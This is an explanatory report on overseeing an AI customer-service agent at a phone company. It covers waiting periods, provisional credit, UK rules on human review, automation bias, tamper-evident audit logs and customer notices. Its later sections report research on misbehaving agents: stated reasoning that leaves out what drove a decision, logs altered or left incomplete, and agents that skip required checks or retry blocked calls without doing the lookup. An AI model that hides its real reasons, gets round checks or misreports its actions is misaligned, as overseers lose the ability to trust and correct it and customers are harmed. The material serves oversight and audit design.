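The left side is the average harm the wait prevents, and the right side is the average harm it causes by delaying customers who should have got what they asked for.

Suppose 5% of an agent's decisions to restart a customer's phone line are wrong, and each wrong restart costs the company $10 of service. Waiting a day after notifying someone would save an average of 50 cents per restart, even if the notice stopped every wrong one. If a day without a phone costs a customer $40 in missed work, the wait would cost an average of $38, because 95% of the restarts are correct. The agent should therefore restart the line at once.

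The result is different for a recovery email, the address that receives password reset links. If 2% of requests to change it come from thieves, each theft does $1,500 of harm, and a notice to the old address stops 80% of thefts, a one-day wait prevents an average loss of $24 per request. A customer who can still log in loses perhaps $1 by waiting, so the wait is worth it.

Waiting a day to change the email address on an account may cost a locked-out customer $40, which is more than the loss the wait prevents. But a thief can also claim to be locked out, so the customer needs a faster identity check, for example in a shop, rather than an immediate change. For everyone else, the company can send bills to the new address immediately and keep sending password reset links to the old one for a day.

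### What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time and the company can restore the previous state. That requires a record of the state, such as the old email address, and a member of staff with the authority and tools to restore it. A correcting entry in the ledger takes seconds to write, but the correction also has to reach every system that used the wrong entry. For example, if the company has already sent an unpaid $15 fee to a debt collector, crediting the fee doesn't stop the collection.

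Whether other people have acted on the change matters too. Tomašev and colleagues class financial trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders as irreversible, unlike drafting an email or flagging a database entry. The phone company can use the same distinction within a single task. Its agent can prepare an account closure, calculate the final bill and show both to the customer without changing anything she would need restored.

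A company can make some actions easier to undo by planning ahead. It could keep a closed line's number out of circulation for 90 days, or hold a disputed fee back from debt collection until someone has reviewed the dispute. These measures leave the company with fewer numbers to give new customers and make it wait longer for money it is owed, but they can reduce a permanent loss to an inconvenience.

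In other cases, the company can only compensate the customer, such as for work shifts she missed while her line was wrongly cut off. If a thief has read her messages, restoring her email address doesn't make them private again. If a stranger now has her old number, the company can give her a new one, pay her reasonable costs, and help her change the number her bank uses for login codes. When deciding whether the agent should act immediately, wait or get human approval, the company should treat actions with such consequences as irreversible, even if it has set money aside for compensation.

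### Provisional credit at US banks

In US banking law, Regulation E gives customers provisional relief during a dispute. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards, cash machines, direct deposits and similar electronic transfers. It doesn't govern a phone company's decision about a late fee, but the company can use the regulation's timetable as a model.

Suppose a customer tells her bank that someone has moved $400 out of her account without her permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, sets out what the bank must do in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*. The full procedure applies if she reports the error within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it, and a phone call is enough to start the investigation. The bank then has ten business days to decide whether there was an error.

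If the bank can't finish in that time, it may take up to 45 days from her report, but it normally has to credit her account with the disputed amount within the first ten business days. It must tell her about the credit within two business days and let her use the money while it investigates. The bank may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorised and has met certain other conditions. It doesn't have to give the credit if it asked her to confirm a phone report in writing and she didn't within ten business days.

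Some transfers have longer limits:

| Disputed transfer | Bank decides or gives provisional credit within | Bank finishes within |
|---|---|---|
| Most transfers | 10 business days | 45 days |
| Debit card purchase, or transfer started abroad | 10 business days | 90 days |
| Transfer within 30 days after the first deposit into the account | 20 business days | 90 days |

Benton (2025), a regulation specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives the same limits in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, and adds that the bank has the burden of proof when a customer disputes a transfer. If the bank can't show that she authorised the transfer, it has to treat the transfer as unauthorised.

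A bank that finds an error must correct it within one business day, restoring any interest the customer lost and refunding any fees it charged her because of the error. If it finds none, it must give her a written explanation and, if she asks, copies of the documents it relied on. It can then take back the credit, but it must tell her the date and the amount. For five business days after that notice, it must honour cheques and preauthorised payments that the credit would have covered, without charging her for an overdraft, so that she has some time to find the money elsewhere.

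This arrangement can lose banks money. FinTech Futures' *CFPB Field Hearing* points out that a bank may be unable to recover a provisional credit if the customer has spent it or closed the account. It adds that this is a bigger problem with prepaid cards, because those customers often have no other account with the bank. It suggests resolving as many disputes as possible before the credit falls due.

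Ten business days is also a long time for someone who needs the $400 for rent, and a bank can prolong the wait by setting conditions before it investigates. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, which reports what US bank examiners find, warns against requiring a police report or a notarised statement first.

The phone company can provide relief much faster because a few days of service cost it little. Suppose a customer says she paid this morning, but the ledger still shows a debt. The ordinary `restart(line)` tool would block the call. A second tool, `restart_for_48_hours(line)`, could restore service while the payment system catches up or an adviser looks at her receipt. The policy check might allow this once every six months, so that nobody can use it to avoid paying indefinitely. If the payment never arrives, the company should warn her a day before it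 suspends the line again.

EPIC, a US privacy organisation, said in its comments on the ICO's draft guidance that people who contest a decision have to gather evidence and wait for a reply, and may have no access to essential services in the meantime. A provisional restart removes most of that harm. It also gives the company a reason to decide promptly, especially if the restart becomes permanent when the company misses its own deadline.

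### Giving notice and waiting

According to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues RFI On TRID Rule, Rescission And Reverse Mortgages* (2026), a US mortgage borrower must receive the final terms and charges at least three business days before completing the loan. If a later change makes the stated annual percentage rate inaccurate, the lender must send new terms and wait another three business days.

In 2026 the CFPB asked for comments on whether these timing rules make it materially harder to get a mortgage. It also asked about a separate three-day period after a refinancing closes. *TRID review triggers battle over refi rescission rules* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association calls that period redundant, while consumer groups call it vital. Any waiting period can raise the same dispute, because it delays every customer to protect the few who object. The phone company can delay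 fewer customers by using waits only where the harm is large and hard to undo.

It can also copy the idea that an important change restarts the waiting period. If the agent announces that it will close the mother's line on Friday, and someone then asks it to close the son's line as well, the second closure needs its own notice and waiting period.

A notice protects the customer only if it reaches her. Like a one-time code, it should go only to contact details that were already on the account, and it should go to all of them. The notice should name the change and the date, and let her stop the change without logging in, since a thief may already have changed the password. Stopping a change should be easier than making one. But a thief could use this to block the real owner's request, so the company should send a disputed change to a person instead of dropping it.

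A customer's silence during a waiting period is weak evidence that she agrees. If she is in hospital for a week, she won't see a message that gives her 24 hours to object. For a new recovery email, the company can also rely on a separate identity check. But she could lose her number if her account is closed, so the company should not close it until a person has spoken to her.

### Freezing an account and refunding a thief

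An account freeze over suspected fraud is hard to time because both acting and waiting can do serious harm. If the suspicion is right, a thief may use any delay to run up charges, and advance notice may warn him. If it's wrong, an innocent customer loses her phone service before she has a chance to explain.

The company can estimate how long a freeze is worthwhile. Suppose one alert in five is a real theft, the thief could take $300 in all, and a freeze costs an innocent customer $40 a day. Freezing every suspected account then prevents an average loss of $60 per alert but costs customers an average of $32 per alert each day. After about 45 hours, the freeze has cost more than it saved, on average. The agent should therefore freeze the account at once, and a person should review it within an hour or two.

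A narrower freeze does less damage. Blocking only premium-rate calls, SIM replacements and changes of email address would stop much of what a thief wants to do, and the customer could still call her doctor. If this cut her loss to $4 a day and stopped the same thefts as the wider freeze, the break-even point would move to almost 19 days.

A refund can be reversible for one customer and irreversible for another. If the company pays an honest customer $200 too much, it can usually recover the money from her next bills, but a thief who gets $200 on his own card will withdraw it and disappear. A provisional credit doesn't prevent this if the company pays it as money he can spend.

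One response to fraud is to slow down all payments. In July 2026 the Republican majority on the US House Financial Services Committee backed slower access to deposited funds as part of an anti-fraud plan (Pape, 2026, *GOP fraud plan*). Slowing all payments also delays honest recipients. If the phone company pays 1,000 refunds a month and ten go to thieves, holding every refund for three days delays 990 honest customers.

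The company would do better to hold only the refunds that go to a new card. If there are 50 of these and they include nine of the ten thefts, the company delays 41 honest customers instead of 990 and misses one thief. It also has to use the three days to contact the account holder or check the card, since a hold without an investigation only delays the loss. The other refunds can go at once to the card used for the original payment, or be credited to the phone bill.

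### What counts as human involvement under UK law

In the UK, the timing of a review can decide whether the law treats a significant decision as solely automated. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 says that a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
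- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case, before the company applies the decision to the customer. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Sampling after the event is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't turn the agent's decisions into human ones. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

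Human review on request doesn't change the classification either. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO regards that as lacking meaningful human involvement. The phone company's fast freeze probably lacks it too, because the agent applies the freeze before any adviser reviews it, even if the review comes only an hour later. The company should therefore provide the legal safeguards for an automated decision.

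According to Legal 500, the ICO wants companies to assess an agent's whole workflow and doesn't accept that human input at one step necessarily makes the outcome a human decision. For instance, an adviser might confirm a customer's identity but have no influence when the agent then judges her reason, refuses the waiver and leaves her line off.

EPIC objects that companies could still escape the rules by having a person press a button while the software makes every decision that matters. The draft partly answers this objection by not counting token involvement as human involvement. But when an adviser approves a refusal, an outsider can't tell from the approval alone whether the adviser thought about it. The ICO asks companies to record how the person was involved, and a record that contains only a name and a click would support EPIC's suspicion.

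A company doesn't need human approval for every significant decision. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, explains that UK law used to prohibit most such decisions by software alone but now generally allows them with safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for special category data, such as information about the customer's hospital stay. Where the law allows automation, a company that can't afford proper human reviews would do better to treat the decision as automated and provide the safeguards than to pay someone to approve it without scrutiny.

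The EU still restricts these decisions under Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links that article to an €825 million fine for Uber, so the UK approach may not be enough for a company that serves customers in both the UK and the EU.

The UK criteria are still a draft. The final guidance was due in summer 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but hadn't appeared by mid-November. A statutory code, which courts will have to consider where relevant, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

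### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it contradicts evidence they can see, which psychologists call automation bias. Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct proposals in a row stops reading new ones properly.

The ICO found signs of weak human review in recruitment. After speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, it concluded that many employers that automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Many had described their tools as support for human decision-makers, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*.

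Companies' own accounts are more favourable. The ICO's cost assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. This doesn't contradict the recruitment findings, because these organisations weren't all recruiters. But the recruitment cases suggest that a company's description of its own reviews is weak evidence that a person is really deciding.

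None of these findings measures how often a reviewer misses a wrong proposal. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to know how many agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making many errors, but they give no number and expect it to depend on the task.

A high approval rate can mean that reviewers are missing mistakes, depending on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an adviser approves 594 of 600 proposed refunds, or 99%. If random samples show that 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, about 30 of the 600 were mistakes. She rejected only six, so at least 24 wrong refunds went through. If only 0.5% of the proposals are wrong, there were about three mistakes, and she may have caught all of them.

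The company can measure how often an adviser catches wrong proposals by adding deliberately wrong ones to the queue, such as a refund for a payment that the customer made only once. The program that executes tool calls blocks these test cases even if the adviser approves them. If an adviser catches 45 of 50, her true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The test should also include proposals that wrongly refuse a customer's request, because an adviser may question a $400 refund more readily than a proposal to leave someone's line off.

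The same method can show how much of the problem is automation bias. The company randomly divides its advisers into two groups and gives both the same test cases. One group sees the agent's proposal from the start, while the other decides first and then sees it. If the first group catches 60 of 100 errors and the second catches 80, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. That would be good evidence for hiding the proposal until the adviser has decided.

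The company should tell advisers that the queue contains test cases. It should use the results to improve the screen and the workload before it blames anyone. Otherwise, advisers may start rejecting good requests to protect themselves.

### 48 seconds per approval

An adviser who has to approve 600 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, or 42 if she takes an hour of breaks. In that time, she has to read the chat, find both payments, check that the company hasn't already refunded one of them, and confirm where the money will go. She can do this for a few simple cases, but probably not for 600 in a row.

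The formula for the agent's refund limit used $5 as the staff cost of a review. If an adviser costs $30 an hour, $5 pays for ten minutes, which allows 48 reviews in a shift. The table compares 48-second and ten-minute reviews of 600 proposed refunds of $400, of which 30 are wrong. The assumed catch rates, chosen for illustration, are 30% of errors at 48 seconds and 90% at ten minutes.

| | 48 seconds each | Ten minutes each |
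|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour shifts needed | 1 | 12.5 |
| Cost of staff | $240 | $3,000 |
| Wrong refunds stopped | 9 | 27 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 21, worth $8,400 | 3, worth $1,200 |
| Total cost | $8,640 | $4,200 |

A manager who looks only at staff costs will choose the fast review, although it costs the company about twice as much overall. The fast review may also fail the ICO's test. The draft criteria set no minimum review time, but an adviser who hasn't had time to read the file can hardly take account of the relevant data.

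If the company can't pay for 12.5 shifts, it should reduce the number of cases rather than the time spent on each. Many cases may share a cause that engineers can fix. If 200 of the 600 proposals come from one payment system that charges people twice, a manager can confirm the fault once and approve a single correction for the 200 accounts, after code has matched each payment. Under UK law, this bulk approval might not count as involvement in each decision, but a full refund of a duplicate charge gives the customer little to contest.

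Advisers should start with cases that leave a customer without service, then take those where a thief may be active. If they take the oldest case first, they may spend the morning on $15 fees while someone further down the queue has no phone. A cap on the number of cases per adviser would stop the time for each case from shrinking whenever the queue grows.

Some requests will still reach their deadline with no answer from the adviser or the customer. The company has to decide beforehand what the software then does, because the default becomes the decision in those cases. Approving everything would reward a thief who sends requests at a busy time, and refusing everything would leave customers without service because the company had too few staff. The defaults below follow the harm that each outcome would do:

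| Account action | Timing | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a line after payment | At once | No answer needed |
| Refuse a restart because the payment is missing | Provisional restart for 48 hours while a person checks | The line stays on |
| Refund $400 | A person decides first | The refund stays pending, and a second adviser gets the case |
| Send reset links to a new email address | Identity check, notice to the old address, one-day wait | The change goes ahead |
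| Issue a replacement SIM | Identity check and a person's approval | The old SIM keeps working |
| Freeze an account over suspected fraud | At once, as narrowly as possible, with a review within two hours | A manager gets the case, and the freeze ends after 45 hours |
| Close an account at the customer's request | A person confirms it with her first | The account stays open, with no charges from the day she asked |

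## Keeping a record that can settle a dispute

Suppose an adviser confirms with a customer that she wants to close her account, the company closes it, and a month later she denies that she agreed. To settle the dispute, the company needs an audit trail, a stored record that lets someone reconstruct what was done to the account, under what authority and on what grounds. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that a record of the final action alone may not show whether the agent had the authority to take it.

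The company can work out what to store from the questions that a dispute raises:

| Question | What to store |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The customer's identity, how she logged in, and when |
| Which agent acted? | The agent's identity and the exact versions of its model, prompt and tools |
| Under whose authority? | The person at the company who authorised the agent, and the token it used |
| On what facts? | Each value the agent received, where it came from, and when |
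| Under which policy? | The version in force and the result of each check |
| Who approved? | The approver, what she saw and exactly what she approved, or a note that the action needed no approval |
| What changed? | The tool call, the values before and after, and the billing system's confirmation |
| What did the company tell the customer? | The message as sent |

The record should hold the values the agent received, not a link to the current ledger. If the agent refused to restart a line at one o'clock and the customer's payment appeared at three, the current ledger makes the refusal look unjustified. The stored balance shows that the agent was working from old data.

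Exact times also matter because a manager may withdraw the agent's permission to waive fees just as a waiver is going through. Bucci and Lu want companies to decide in advance whether such an action may finish and how to record it.

### A record of the $15 waiver

```
{
  "record": "R-70412",
  "case": "C-88107",
  "outcome": "granted",
  "request": {
    "customer": "customer-48213",
    "account": "A-1093",
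    "login": "password",
    "received": "2026-11-01T11:59:58Z",
    "wanted": "waive October late fee",
    "message": "chat-88107/1"
  },
  "agent": {
    "id": "support-agent-7",
    "model": "supplier-model-2026-09-14",
    "prompt": "v31",
    "tools": "v12"
  },
  "authority": {
    "granted_by": "head-of-billing",
    "policy": "late-fees v8, section 2",
    "token": "T-5521",
    "human_approval": "not required"
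  },
  "facts": [
    {"from": "billing", "at": "12:00:31Z", "late_fee": 15.00},
    {"from": "billing", "at": "12:00:31Z", "waivers_12_months": 0},
    {"from": "customer", "reason": "chat-88107/1", "verified": false}
  ],
  "judgement": {
    "question": "good reason for paying late?",
    "answer": "yes",
    "stated_reason": "note-88107/2"
  },
  "checks": {
    "account_matches_token": "pass",
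    "fee_matches_bill": "pass",
    "no_earlier_waiver": "pass",
    "caps": "pass"
  },
  "action": {
    "call": "waive_fee(A-1093, $15)",
    "charge": "late-fee-2026-10"
  },
  "effect": {
    "confirmed_by": "billing",
    "ledger_entry": "L-3391827",
    "fee_before": 15.00,
    "fee_after": 0.00,
    "at": "12:01:21Z"
  },
  "told_customer": {
    "text": "We have removed the $15 late fee from your October bill.",
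    "at": "12:01:26Z"
  },
  "previous_hash": "9b04...e1",
  "hash": "52fa...7d"
}
```

The customer's message about her hospital stay is in a separate store, and the record only points to it, so fewer people need to see it. The two hash entries, shortened here, help reveal later changes to the record. The restart of her line has its own record with the same case number.

If the company later reverses the waiver, it should add a new record that refers to this one. Blackburn and colleagues propose the same for payments. In their design, nobody edits the sealed record of a completed payment, and any reversal or dispute goes into a linked supplement.

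Standards don't yet guarantee this much detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 internet standards draft that lists seven minimum fields for an agent's log. The fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A phone company that stored only those fields might know that its agent had made a refund, but not how much it paid or to which card.

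### A record of a refusal

A system that logs only changes to accounts would miss refusals, but the phone company's agent submits each one as a tool call, so the company can record it. Here, a customer whose phone works says that she forgot to pay while moving house:

```
{
  "record": "R-70431",
  "case": "C-88126",
  "outcome": "refused",
  "request": {
    "customer": "customer-51877",
    "account": "A-2250",
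    "login": "password",
    "received": "2026-11-01T12:14:09Z",
    "wanted": "waive October late fee",
    "message": "chat-88126/1"
  },
  "agent": {
    "id": "support-agent-7",
    "model": "supplier-model-2026-09-14",
    "prompt": "v31",
    "tools": "v12"
  },
  "authority": {
    "granted_by": "head-of-billing",
    "policy": "late-fees v8, section 2",
    "token": "T-5540",
    "human_approval": "not required: line active, $15 at stake"
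  },
  "facts": [
    {"from": "billing", "at": "12:14:30Z", "late_fee": 15.00},
    {"from": "billing", "at": "12:14:30Z", "waivers_12_months": 0},
    {"from": "network", "at": "12:14:31Z", "line": "active"},
    {"from": "customer", "reason": "chat-88126/1", "verified": false}
  ],
  "judgement": {
    "question": "good reason for paying late?",
    "answer": "no",
    "reason_code": "forgot-moving-house",
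    "stated_reason": "note-88126/2"
  },
  "checks": {
    "account_matches_token": "pass",
    "agent_may_refuse_alone": "pass"
  },
  "action": {"call": "refuse_waiver(A-2250, forgot-moving-house)"},
  "effect": {"ledger_change": "none", "fee_still_owed": 15.00},
  "told_customer": {
    "text": "We can't remove this fee. You can ask a person to review it.",
    "at": "12:15:02Z"
  },
  "previous_hash": "c83d...09",
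  "hash": "e417...b2"
}
```

A reviewer can see that the customer met every condition except having a good reason, so the only question in dispute is whether moving house counts as one. If a manager decides it does, the company can search for the same reason code and refund everyone else the agent refused on that ground. The company should also keep a record of the chats it flags for ending without a decision.

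### When the log names only the customer

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that systems often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. Suppose a phone company's log reads "customer-48213 changed the email address". The customer may have changed it herself, a thief may have used her password, or the agent may have misread her message. The company can't tell which, even though the entry seems to prove that she did it.

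The same gap makes a fault harder to repair. If one version of the agent spent a night changing the wrong accounts, the company can't separate the agent's changes from those that customers made themselves. The token that names both parties solves this only if the company copies both names into the log. If a customer's own agent logs in with her password, the company may have no second name to copy, so it should record only that someone used her login.

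An agent's own note that somebody approved an action has a similar weakness. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat window, but the separate system that issues permissions has no record of an approval. The confirmation shows only that someone using that account clicked. For the disputed closure, the approval record should therefore come from the system the adviser works in, and a recording of her call with the customer would be better still.

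### What the model wrote and what caused its decision

The company can reproduce the result of its policy check exactly by running version 8 of the code on the stored facts (a $15 fee and no earlier waiver). The model's judgement about the hospital stay is harder to reproduce, because a model can answer differently on a second run and the supplier may have withdrawn the version used.

The record also holds the model's stated reason, which may come from its chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer. But the stated reason may not be what caused the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements for faithful reasoning: the text must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. If the agent writes that it waived the fee because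 of the hospital stay, but would have refused if the customer hadn't threatened to leave, its reasoning is incomplete because it omits the threat.

Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text first, mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper cites Young (2026), who measured faithfulness at between 39.7% and 89.9% in 12 models and found that training method predicted it better than model size did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

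The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which a model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" None of these tests was about late fees, so the percentages don't carry over to the phone company's agent. But the tests do show that a reviewer shouldn't assume a convincing explanation is the real one, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the same warning.

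A reviewer can still use the stated reason to find errors. If the agent wrote that the customer had an earlier waiver but the ledger has none, the agent made a mistake, whatever caused its decision. If it mentioned her nationality, the company should investigate. But if it didn't, that is only weak evidence that nationality played no part. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful but left key factors out of their reasoning.

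The company can learn more by changing one fact and running the request again. Suppose the agent waives the fee in 19 of 20 runs when the customer mentions the hospital, and in 4 of 20 when she says she forgot. Her reason clearly affects the outcome. If the second figure were 18, the hospital stay would explain little, even if the agent cited it every time. The test shows how the model tends to behave, but it can't establish what caused one decision in November. The company should therefore defend or correct that decision based on the facts and the policy, not the model's explanation.

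### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash of the record before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

A toy version uses only an amount. Each hash comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the amount in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 123.

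| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Waive $15 | 7 × 123 + 15 = 876 | 876 |
| Refund $90 | 7 × 876 + 90 = 6,222 | 222 |
| Refund $120 | 7 × 222 + 120 = 1,674 | 674 |

If an employee changes the $90 refund to $40 to hide part of it, the second hash recalculates to 172, which doesn't match the stored 222. If the employee replaces that hash too, the third recalculates to 324, which doesn't match the stored 674. A real chain applies a function such as SHA-256 to the whole record, which, unlike the toy rule, makes it impractical to find a different record with the same hash.

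An employee who controls the whole log can alter a record and recalculate every hash after it, or delete the last few records. As a partial remedy, *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes regularly copying the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. If an outside auditor holds last night's hash, the employee can't rewrite yesterday's records unnoticed.

A hash chain doesn't show that a record was true in the first place. The harness, the program that runs an agent and calls its tools, usually writes the agent's log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

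Logs can also lose information by accident. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, another harness, SWE-agent, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

### A second record that the agent doesn't write

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then altered one detail in each of 115 logs and asked models and people whether the altered and original logs were genuine. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. A majority vote of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. In 91% of runs, the same model could name the fault the agent had been working on, so a log can be useful to an engineer but poor evidence in a dispute.

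Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. In one test, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These agents wrote software, so the test would need to be repeated with agents that do customer service.

Zhao proves a related limit, which is that an agent's log can't establish that the agent granted no waivers beyond those it logged. The logs for two nights could be identical even if the agent granted an unlogged waiver on one of them, and anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict about both nights. Signing the log doesn't change this.

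The phone company already has a second record of its waivers in the billing ledger. It should check the agent's log against the ledger, and the ledger against the log. A credit with no agent record suggests a gap in the log, and a waiver record with no credit suggests that the customer never got her money. Refusals never reach the ledger, so the second record of those has to be the chat system's copy of the messages, which a different team should control.

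Zhao also proposes that the company define a claim precisely before checking it. "Our agent follows the rules" is too vague, but an auditor can check "under version 8 of the policy, no customer got a second waiver in October within twelve months of the first" against the ledger. One proven violation contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the ledger covers every October waiver. If a storage failure has destroyed part of that evidence and the rest shows no violation, the auditor should report the claim as undecidable.

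### Searching the records for skipped checks

An agent can reach the right result without checking the facts. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline customer who asks to cancel and says she booked this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. If the agent believes her without looking up the booking and she is telling the truth, the final record is correct, but a customer who lied could have got the same cancellation.

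The IBM researchers built a way to find such cases in stored records. A language model turns the airline's policy into code, which identifies the facts the policy requires for each change the agent made. A second program then searches the record before that change for any lookup that would have supplied those facts. If it finds none, the change counts as a near-miss.

In one study, six models attempted the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-bench four times each. Among runs in which the agent changed a booking, 8% to 17% were near-misses, in which the agent reached the right result without making a necessary check. Most often, agents failed to confirm that a new flight was available. Some also relied on the payment method in the original booking, which might no longer have been valid.

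The search also needs testing. One researcher marked about 400 runs by hand. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near-miss without a false alarm, but about six in ten alarms from a program written by GPT-5.1-Codex were false. The study covers one airline policy and mostly 2025 models, so its rates give a reason to look for near-misses but shouldn't be used as estimates for a phone company in late 2026.

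Safeguards can raise or lower the rate of near-misses. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), feedback from a second model about which step was missing reduced near-misses for every agent tested. ToolGuard, a code-based safeguard, increased them, apparently because agents changed the details of a blocked call and tried again without doing the lookup. But ToolGuard looks facts up itself, so a near-miss by the agent doesn't always mean the facts went unchecked.

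The phone company's policy check likewise counts earlier waivers itself, so its lookups belong in the log too. Near-misses matter most where the code can't help, such as when an account has two lines in arrears and the agent never asks which one the customer means.

Other faults appear only when several records are read together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. Splitting an $800 refund into four smaller ones could do this if the company limited each refund but not the total per customer. Auditors therefore need to be able to group records by customer, charge, agent and approver.

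### How long to keep the records and who may read them

A detailed record helps a customer prove her case, but it may also contain private information, such as details of a hospital stay, that a thief or a curious employee could find. If the company deletes everything after 30 days to protect her privacy, the record could be gone before she notices the agent's mistake on her next bill. UK and EU data protection law sets no fixed retention period, but it forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

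The phone company can keep different parts of the record for different periods. It might delete the chat after six months and keep the decision record for six years, which is the usual time limit for a contract claim in England and Wales. If a customer disputes a decision, the company should keep everything related to it until the dispute ends. It should also keep records of refusals for as long as records of grants, or the evidence of wrong refusals will disappear first.

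Deleting a message would normally break a hash chain. The design in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each hash from the decision and a digest of the message (another short code) instead of the message. When the period ends, the software erases the encrypted message, keeps the rest of the row and adds a record of the erasure, and the chain still passes its check. Someone could still guess a short message such as "I was in hospital", calculate its digest and see whether it matches. Mixing a secret random number into each digest, and erasing that number with the message, prevents this.

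Few people need the whole record:

| Reader | What they need | What the company should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Versions, tool calls, errors and check results | Names and messages, unless a fault can't be traced without them |
| Adviser handling a dispute | The full record of that case | Other customers' cases |
| Auditor | A random sample, with copies taken directly from the billing and chat systems | Messages outside the sample |
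| Customer | Her request, the facts used, the decision and what the company told her | Other people's data and details that would help a thief pass an identity check |

Nobody listed in the table should be able to edit a record, and the system should also log each time someone opens one. On a shared account, the company also has to decide which lines each person can see. For example, a son may be entitled to see that his mother's fee was removed, but not why she paid late.

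### Which laws require these logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. This requirement was due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, but an amendment in July postponed it. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Most customer-service agents probably fall outside Article 12, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary customer service. An agent that waives late fees and restarts phone lines is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that decides whether a new customer's credit is good enough for a phone contract could be, since the list includes creditworthiness assessments. A company that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

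*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Article 12, even where it applies, doesn't require logs to have cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Older laws can require records whether or not a company uses AI. Under UK and EU data protection law, a company must be able to show that it handled personal data lawfully, which is difficult without a record of what its agent did. In the US, Regulation E requires banks to keep evidence of their compliance for at least two years, so a bank that uses an agent for disputed transfers already needs records of how it handled them.

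## Telling the customer and handling a challenge

The customer who forgot to pay while moving house can dispute the agent's refusal only if she knows the reason for it. The phone company has the reason on record but told her only, "We can't remove this fee. You can ask a person to review it." She has to guess what to argue. She might spend an hour looking for proof that she has since paid the bill, which nobody doubts, and never explain how the move made her late.

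### A bad notice and a good one

A longer message can be worse:

> We carefully reviewed your request, but unfortunately it does not meet our criteria. If you need more help, you can return to this chat.

The customer may think that a person read her request. She doesn't learn which rule she failed or what counted against her, and the only route left to her leads back to the agent that refused her. This notice would serve her better:

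> We have not removed the $15 late fee from your October bill. An AI agent made this decision on 1 November, and no member of our staff took part in it. We remove one late fee in twelve months if you had a good reason for paying late. You have had no fee removed in the past twelve months. You told us that you forgot to pay because you were moving house, and the agent did not accept this as a good reason. Our policy accepts illness, a death in the family or a bank error. If any of this is wrong, or you want to add something, you can press "Ask a person", call us or write to us. Someone who can change the decision will reply by 8 November. You don't have to pay the $15 before then, and we won't cut off your line over it.

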